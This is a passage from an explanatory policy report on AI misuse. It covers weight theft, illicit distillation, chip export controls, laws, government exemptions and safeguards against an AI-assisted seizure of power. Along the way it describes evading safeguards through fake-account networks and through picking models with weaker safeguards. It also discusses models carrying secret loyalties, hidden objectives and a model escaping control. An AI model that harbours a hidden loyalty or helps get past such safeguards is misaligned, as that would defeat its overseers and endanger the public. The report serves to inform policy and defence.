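Neither method would do much against a tyrant. Building a biological weapon requires specialised knowledge that few other people need, so a developer can remove some of it without ruining the model. But a police force that wants to profile dissidents needs a model that can read, summarise and write software. A developer can't remove those skills and still have a useful product. Hacking skill is also hard to remove because it relies so heavily on ordinary programming.

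### Stealing the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
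| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading cyber powers | $10 million |
| 5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The report's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access and restricting how much data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the system let only ten gigabytes out a day, copying it would take 100 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Customers could still use the model normally under such a limit because its answers are tiny compared with its weights.

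In May 2025, Anthropic introduced such a limit as part of a stricter security standard. The company designed the standard to stop terrorist groups, organised criminals and most corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. Terrorists would also struggle to run a stolen frontier model, so the main danger from theft comes from states, unless a thief publishes the weights.

Employees can also steal secrets. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. He didn't take a model's weights, but the case shows that a developer needs protection from its own staff as well as from outsiders. Many of the measures that stop a spy would also make it harder for an executive to secretly tamper with a model.

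### Copying models through distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, meaning covert, industrial-scale copying without permission. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of this and gives figures for five.

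| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

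Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly collected such records by reselling access to American models through a shell company. Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, so the companies used networks of fake accounts. Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in one group, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

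Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, thought he was asking Moonshot's model, Kimi, whether a person under surveillance in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a records system for a city's police thought they were using DeepSeek. Anthropic bars both these users and this kind of use, but the requests still reached Claude because they came through another company.

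Outsiders can't check these accusations against Anthropic's account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its report includes no reply from them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected similar claims made in an American intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms. Even if the figures are all correct, they measure how much the companies asked, not how much their models improved. Some exchanges, for example, only checked or tidied up other training data.

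If distillation explains part of the companies' progress, it also affects what terrorists can download, because most of these companies publish weights. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. This is a problem for data filtering, since a developer could remove every document about pathogens and still bring back some of the ability through general reasoning.

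Restricting access seems to slow copying. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, which the public can use, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

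In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have so far taken no punitive action. They have discussed making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb, but it would not affect someone who downloads a model to plan an attack.

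### Limiting the supply of chips

A state that can't buy, steal or copy a good enough model may build one, which requires many advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, and most of the best are American designs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are easier to control than weights because they have to be physically shipped, while weights are files that are easy to copy.

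The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. By May no chips had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

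Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. American officials had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) says its new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

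The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on.

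"Large amounts" means the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of the 880,000 that officials had approved for direct sale. Even so, 750 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do the calculations that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from January 2026, in a little over seven months. Training GPT-5 would take them about seven years. The threshold therefore wouldn't stop a patient company from training a good model, but it would make training a frontier model very hard. These figures leave out failed attempts and experiments, which would add a lot of computation.

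The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

### Smuggling and efficiency

Export controls have not stopped chip smuggling. In 2025, the American think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, so the true scale is largely unknown. The most prominent recent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. American agents investigated the company for months, and the government restricted exports to it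 and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November.

Developers have also learned to build capable models with fewer chips. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150, though Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a tenth as much computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, Kimi's score may overstate its ability for the reasons Epoch AI gives, and distillation could account for some of the saving. But if even half of the saving is real, a state with a fixed supply of chips can build better models every year.

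Supporters of export controls reply that American companies benefit from the same discoveries and have more chips to apply them to, so the controls can preserve their lead. This is a good argument if the aim is to stay ahead of China's army, but a weaker one if the aim is to limit repression, which doesn't require a frontier model, as the case in Mali showed.

Chip limits may do more against nationwide repression. A government that wants a model to read everyone's messages must run many copies all day, and each copy takes up chips that the government could have used for something else. A shortage would force officials to choose whom to watch. The limits could also affect terrorists indirectly, since Chinese developers publish most of the best open-weight models and would probably improve them more slowly with fewer chips. Nvidia and other opponents argue that the controls give China more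 reason to make its own chips, which the United States could not restrict.

### Checking where the chips are

An exporter usually knows where it first sent a chip, but not where the chip is a year later. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and can't be in mainland China, which is farther away.

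A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay looks the same as distance. The test also fails if somebody extracts the secret key and answers from another computer. Inspectors would have to visit data centres whose chips stopped replying, but they would need far fewer visits than without the test.

Congress is considering whether to require something like this. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, would make exporters build location checks into advanced chips. Another, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese police contractor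 is renting it, so the data centre's operator must still find out who its customers are.

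## Laws, audits and limits on governments

Laws on the misuse of AI mostly apply to companies. They require developers to test models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, which may make it harder for terrorists to get help from the models. Fewer laws limit what a government may do with the same models, and most of those make exceptions for national security.

### What developers must do

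The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law on AI developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The risks it requires them to examine include hacking, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

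California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine model developers since August | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
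| Assessing misuse | Developer must test the model and reduce systemic risks | Developer must publish its framework and a report on each new model | Developer must publish its safety framework |
| Security | Adequate protection of the model | Framework must cover theft and tampering by outsiders and staff | Framework must cover security |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
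| Independent audit | The code of practice calls for outside evaluators in most cases | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU and about $1 million in California. A developer in California can also comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. It may later weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

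California's law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attacks that GAO's investigators planned with four chatbots would probably not count. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the plans involved a homemade bomb and the use of drones or firearms against the electricity grid. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and GAO found that the details it obtained were not new.

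Nearly all the documented terrorist uses of AI, including Boko Haram's, are of this smaller kind. A developer can obey California's law while its chatbot helps someone plan a bombing. Legislators had reason to start with the worst cases, because a duty to prevent every crime would be impossible to meet. Developers may also not have to report stolen weights, because the law counts theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code asks developers to report such a theft within five days.

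On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of a president whose government buys its products. The accord therefore depends on the president's interest in it, so it offers little protection against misuse by a president.

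### What Congress has proposed since GAO's tests

GAO published its results on 18 November 2026, and two proposals followed the next day. In one, three members of the House of Representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine developers that break the rules, and create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could pass stronger laws.

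Congresswoman Lori Trahan published a summary of her proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is when researchers most fear that an executive could insert a secret loyalty unnoticed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

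Congress's two proposals in response to GAO were still outlines by then. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's investigation, plans hearings in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The American rules that bind developers still come mainly from the states.

Two congressmen introduced the most demanding bill on testing, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November, before GAO's results. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews and ruled out compulsory licensing. The NSA has the expertise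 for such tests, but it is also a spy agency and would see every powerful hacking model before the public did.

### Exemptions for governments

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies. The Act applies to a program for analysing crowds that a company sells to a city's police, but not to the same program built solely for an intelligence service, although the service may have more power and less public scrutiny. If the service later lent the program to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

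EU governments had a legal reason for the exemption, since the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. They also argue that an intelligence agency cannot publish its methods without helping the people it is watching. That is a good argument for secret oversight by judges or a parliamentary committee, but it doesn't justify having no oversight. Each country's laws determine whether such oversight exists.

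California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's published framework need not address risks from a federal agency's lawful use of its model. The law treats the government as a possible victim of misuse or a recipient of reports, but rarely as a possible misuser.

### What limits a state's own use

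Courts provide some of the strongest limits on governments that obey their rulings. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of where a suspect's phone has been. In 2020, England's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force later resumed using the technology under narrower rules.

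In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from images online, apparently with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro. A court then fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and stopped carrying out the European court's judgments.

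Surveillance law also tends to regulate how the state collects data more than how it analyses that data. A police force may have lawfully recorded a square for years to investigate thefts. With AI, it can search those recordings for everyone who attended more than one demonstration there, without collecting anything new.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, and using biometric data to infer someone's politics or religion. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent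 authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

These exceptions are reasonable in a country with honest courts, but elsewhere a government that calls its opponents terrorists could use the terrorism exception against a protest. The ban also applies only to live identification. Police may still search recorded footage later, under rules for "high-risk" systems that the EU has postponed until December 2027.

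The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. No other treaty addresses AI-assisted seizures of power so directly. But the treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as they respect human rights law and democratic processes. A leader dismantling those processes would probably claim to be protecting national security.

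Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and Russia was one of the three countries against. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a ban. Even a ban might do little to protect protesters, because the treaty covers armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Human rights law would apply instead if a robot fired on a crowd in peacetime.

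Several US senators want to limit the military's use of AI by law. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three bills from 2026 that would keep people in control of nuclear weapons or lethal force. The most detailed, Adam Schiff's HALO Act, would make a named commander responsible for each use of force with AI weapons and require records of how targets were chosen. It would also forbid the Pentagon to profile people based "solely" on constitutionally protected activities. The word "solely" could weaken the ban, because an official could justify profiling someone for their politics by adding another reason, such as a trip abroad.

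Some limits on military AI may become law through the annual US defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate's efforts still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The bill was in doubt in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described disputes over the size of the defence budget and possible renewed military action against Iran.

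### Remedies against a seizure of power

None of these laws was written to stop a small group from using AI to replace the people who might resist the group. Forethought proposes several remedies, which it says must be ready before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, but each remedy depends on someone a plotter could try to remove.

Independent auditors could search a model for secret loyalties before an army or ministry used it. Questioning the model is unlikely to be enough, so Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, the code and records of who changed what. It cites an experiment in which teams with the training data found a model's hidden objective and a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors could then record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer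 match.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the model has not changed since the audit, so any hidden loyalty that the auditors missed would still be there. A chief executive could give the auditors false records, and a head of state could appoint friendly auditors or exempt a military model in the name of secrecy. Having the legislature choose some of the auditors would help, as would a law barring the army from using a model that had not passed an audit.

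Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, much as armies teach soldiers to do. Forethought proposes writing this requirement into government contracts and the documents that describe how a model should behave, then having outside testers try to get the model to help with a coup. A refusal could stop a plot, and an inspector could learn of the attempt from a record of the refusal.

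The records matter because a plotter can try again. If a model refuses 99% of unlawful orders and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance that at least one will work. If the system locks after three refusals and calls an inspector, the chance falls to about 3%. That is still far too high for an armed robot, which could kill many people by obeying one unlawful order. Forethought says the armed forces should not deploy such systems until they are much more reliable.

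A plotter might get the model's help without breaking the rule, by dividing the coup into tasks that look lawful, giving the model a forged court order or getting a loyal parliament to change the law. In a constitutional crisis, the model could refuse to use force until a court had ruled on which orders were legal, but an enemy might attack while it waited. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar concern about refusals when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

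Sharing access to AI would give the president's opponents some of the same abilities. Forethought wants general-purpose AI to be available to the public where this is safe, and otherwise at least to the legislature, oversight bodies and many people within the developer. A parliamentary committee with a strong model could check thousands of defence contracts for signs that one person was gaining control of the army's robots. But the model would be of little use without the contracts, which a president could classify. The president could also cut the committee's budget or rely on a parliamentary majority that didn't want to investigate.

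Procurement officials could buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single secret loyalty controlled every system. They could also have one company's model check another's software. These measures protect much less if the suppliers all built on the same original model, or used it to write their code, because their systems might all inherit its secret loyalty. They also don't stop a president who openly commands every system. Forethought therefore wants to divide command as well, so that no individual can direct enough AI weapons to stage a coup.

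Forethought hopes contracts will be hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this is too optimistic, since the department could replace a supplier whose terms it disliked. Having several suppliers can protect against a treacherous company, but it also makes it easier for a government to drop a company that refuses its demands.

Whistleblowers can reveal orders that no technical test would detect. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents, and large developers there must provide an anonymous way to report dangers. The HALO Act would create confidential channels for military staff. An engineer who discovers suspicious training data but doesn't work on safety may have to rely on general employment law, and someone who gives classified information to the press risks prison. A ruler can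 also wait until AI has replaced most of the people who might speak out. To make secret loyalties harder to insert, Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of a model's development, even after AI can do all the work. This would also keep some potential whistleblowers in place.

A ruler who is already powerful enough could remove all five protections. Forethought argues that they would still prevent many attempts, because some people would seize power only if it were easy. Removing an auditor, a supplier and a parliamentary committee takes time, and each removal gives others a warning. The protections are therefore most useful in a working democracy and would do little in Iran or China, where the ruler already controls the institutions that would run them.

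### Central or dispersed control

Many measures that keep AI from terrorists also concentrate power. Cook, Klein and Molas (2024) write in *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* that a single entity can manage centralised AI more easily but may misuse its power, while decentralised AI is more democratic but harder to regulate.

One argument for central control is that it could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10%. Replacing all five with one well-guarded project would lower that chance to 2% and leave no competitors to race against. The government could also check every user once and stop a dangerous model everywhere at the same time.

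However, if a single national project built the best AI, a plotter would have to capture only that project, and nobody outside it would have a comparable model to detect him with. Forethought accepts such a project only if it is needed to reduce other risks and has strong protections. Spreading control across several projects also protects against honest mistakes, because users can switch to another model if one developer or official makes a bad decision.

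Congress faces a smaller version of this choice whenever it considers who should be able to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | An incident outside testing, with a system that customers can use |
| American AI Security Act | The government, after an NSA review before release | Developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations |
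| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A general pause until the department has staff and rules, then a ban on superintelligence |

The Kill Switch Act would work quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the department is required to consult only people in the executive branch, so a president who wanted to disable a model that journalists or opponents relied on would face little resistance inside the process. The bill also excludes systems that a company has not offered to others, so it would not cover an executive's private model, which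 Forethought worries about most.

Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's approval, which is a check on a president. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in making its products hard to stop, and the dangers listed in the bill do not include mass surveillance or a coup. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest in giving the government power over AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A department with such powers could slow a dangerous AI race, but a future president would appoint its head.

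Requiring several people to approve an order can reduce both the risk of approving an unlawful order and the risk of refusing a necessary one. Suppose each official independently has a 5% chance of approving an unlawful shutdown and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one. If two of three officials must approve, the group has about a 0.7% chance of approving an unlawful shutdown and a 2.8% chance of refusing a necessary one.

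| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful order goes ahead | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | Less than 0.0001% | 41% |

On both measures, requiring three approvals out of five is better than letting one official decide, while requiring all five makes it too easy to block a necessary order. This advantage is lost if the president can dismiss all five, because they would then tend to decide as the president wished. The approvals should therefore come from people with different employers, such as a judge, a regulator and members of both parties in Congress. To avoid delay, one official could order a model stopped immediately, but the order would lapse after three days unless the others agreed.

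States also disperse power. If the federal government passes a weak law or stops enforcing it, California can still act, unless Congress has overridden its rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, objects that companies may face conflicting duties. His example in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) is laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data they would need to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that even a three-year ban on state rules is "a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states may exceed would preserve their ability to act, though companies would still face some conflicting rules.

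The best answer also depends on what the authorities control. A tyrant would gain little from controlling a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, so strict central rules on biology carry little political risk. He would gain much more from exclusive use of the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Governments can therefore centralise checks on biological knowledge while keeping general AI capabilities widely distributed. Hacking is the hardest case, because the same skill helps terrorists, defenders and a president who wants to break into parliament's computers.

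### Agreements with authoritarian states

National laws can't stop a terrorist from using a model that another country publishes. In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for warning China about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that another exchange was due by November. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure channel with China and compared it to the Soviet-era "red phone".

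Such talks are most promising where both governments fear the same thing. Both want to prevent small groups from building biological weapons, and to avoid mistaking an attack by runaway software for an attack by the other. They could warn each other when model weights are stolen, share methods for screening DNA orders and agree on tests for models before release. In a modest precedent, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but each side had its own reasons to keep the promise.

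A promise between two governments not to train a dangerous model would be much harder to keep, because the one that cheated might gain a decisive lead. Inspectors could count chips and check how data centres used them, but both governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most secret sites. The Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme is a reason to insist on such checks.

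These agreements are unlikely to protect Uyghurs or Chinese dissidents, because the Chinese government, which watches them, would be a party. Cooperation against terrorism could even harm them. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, obliges countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that some governments punish criticism that severely. The treaty allows countries to refuse some requests, but this protects people only if a country is willing to refuse. An AI agreement could avoid much of this danger by limiting cooperation to technical warnings. A government can report that someone has stolen a model, or that a safeguard has failed, without naming any of the model's users.
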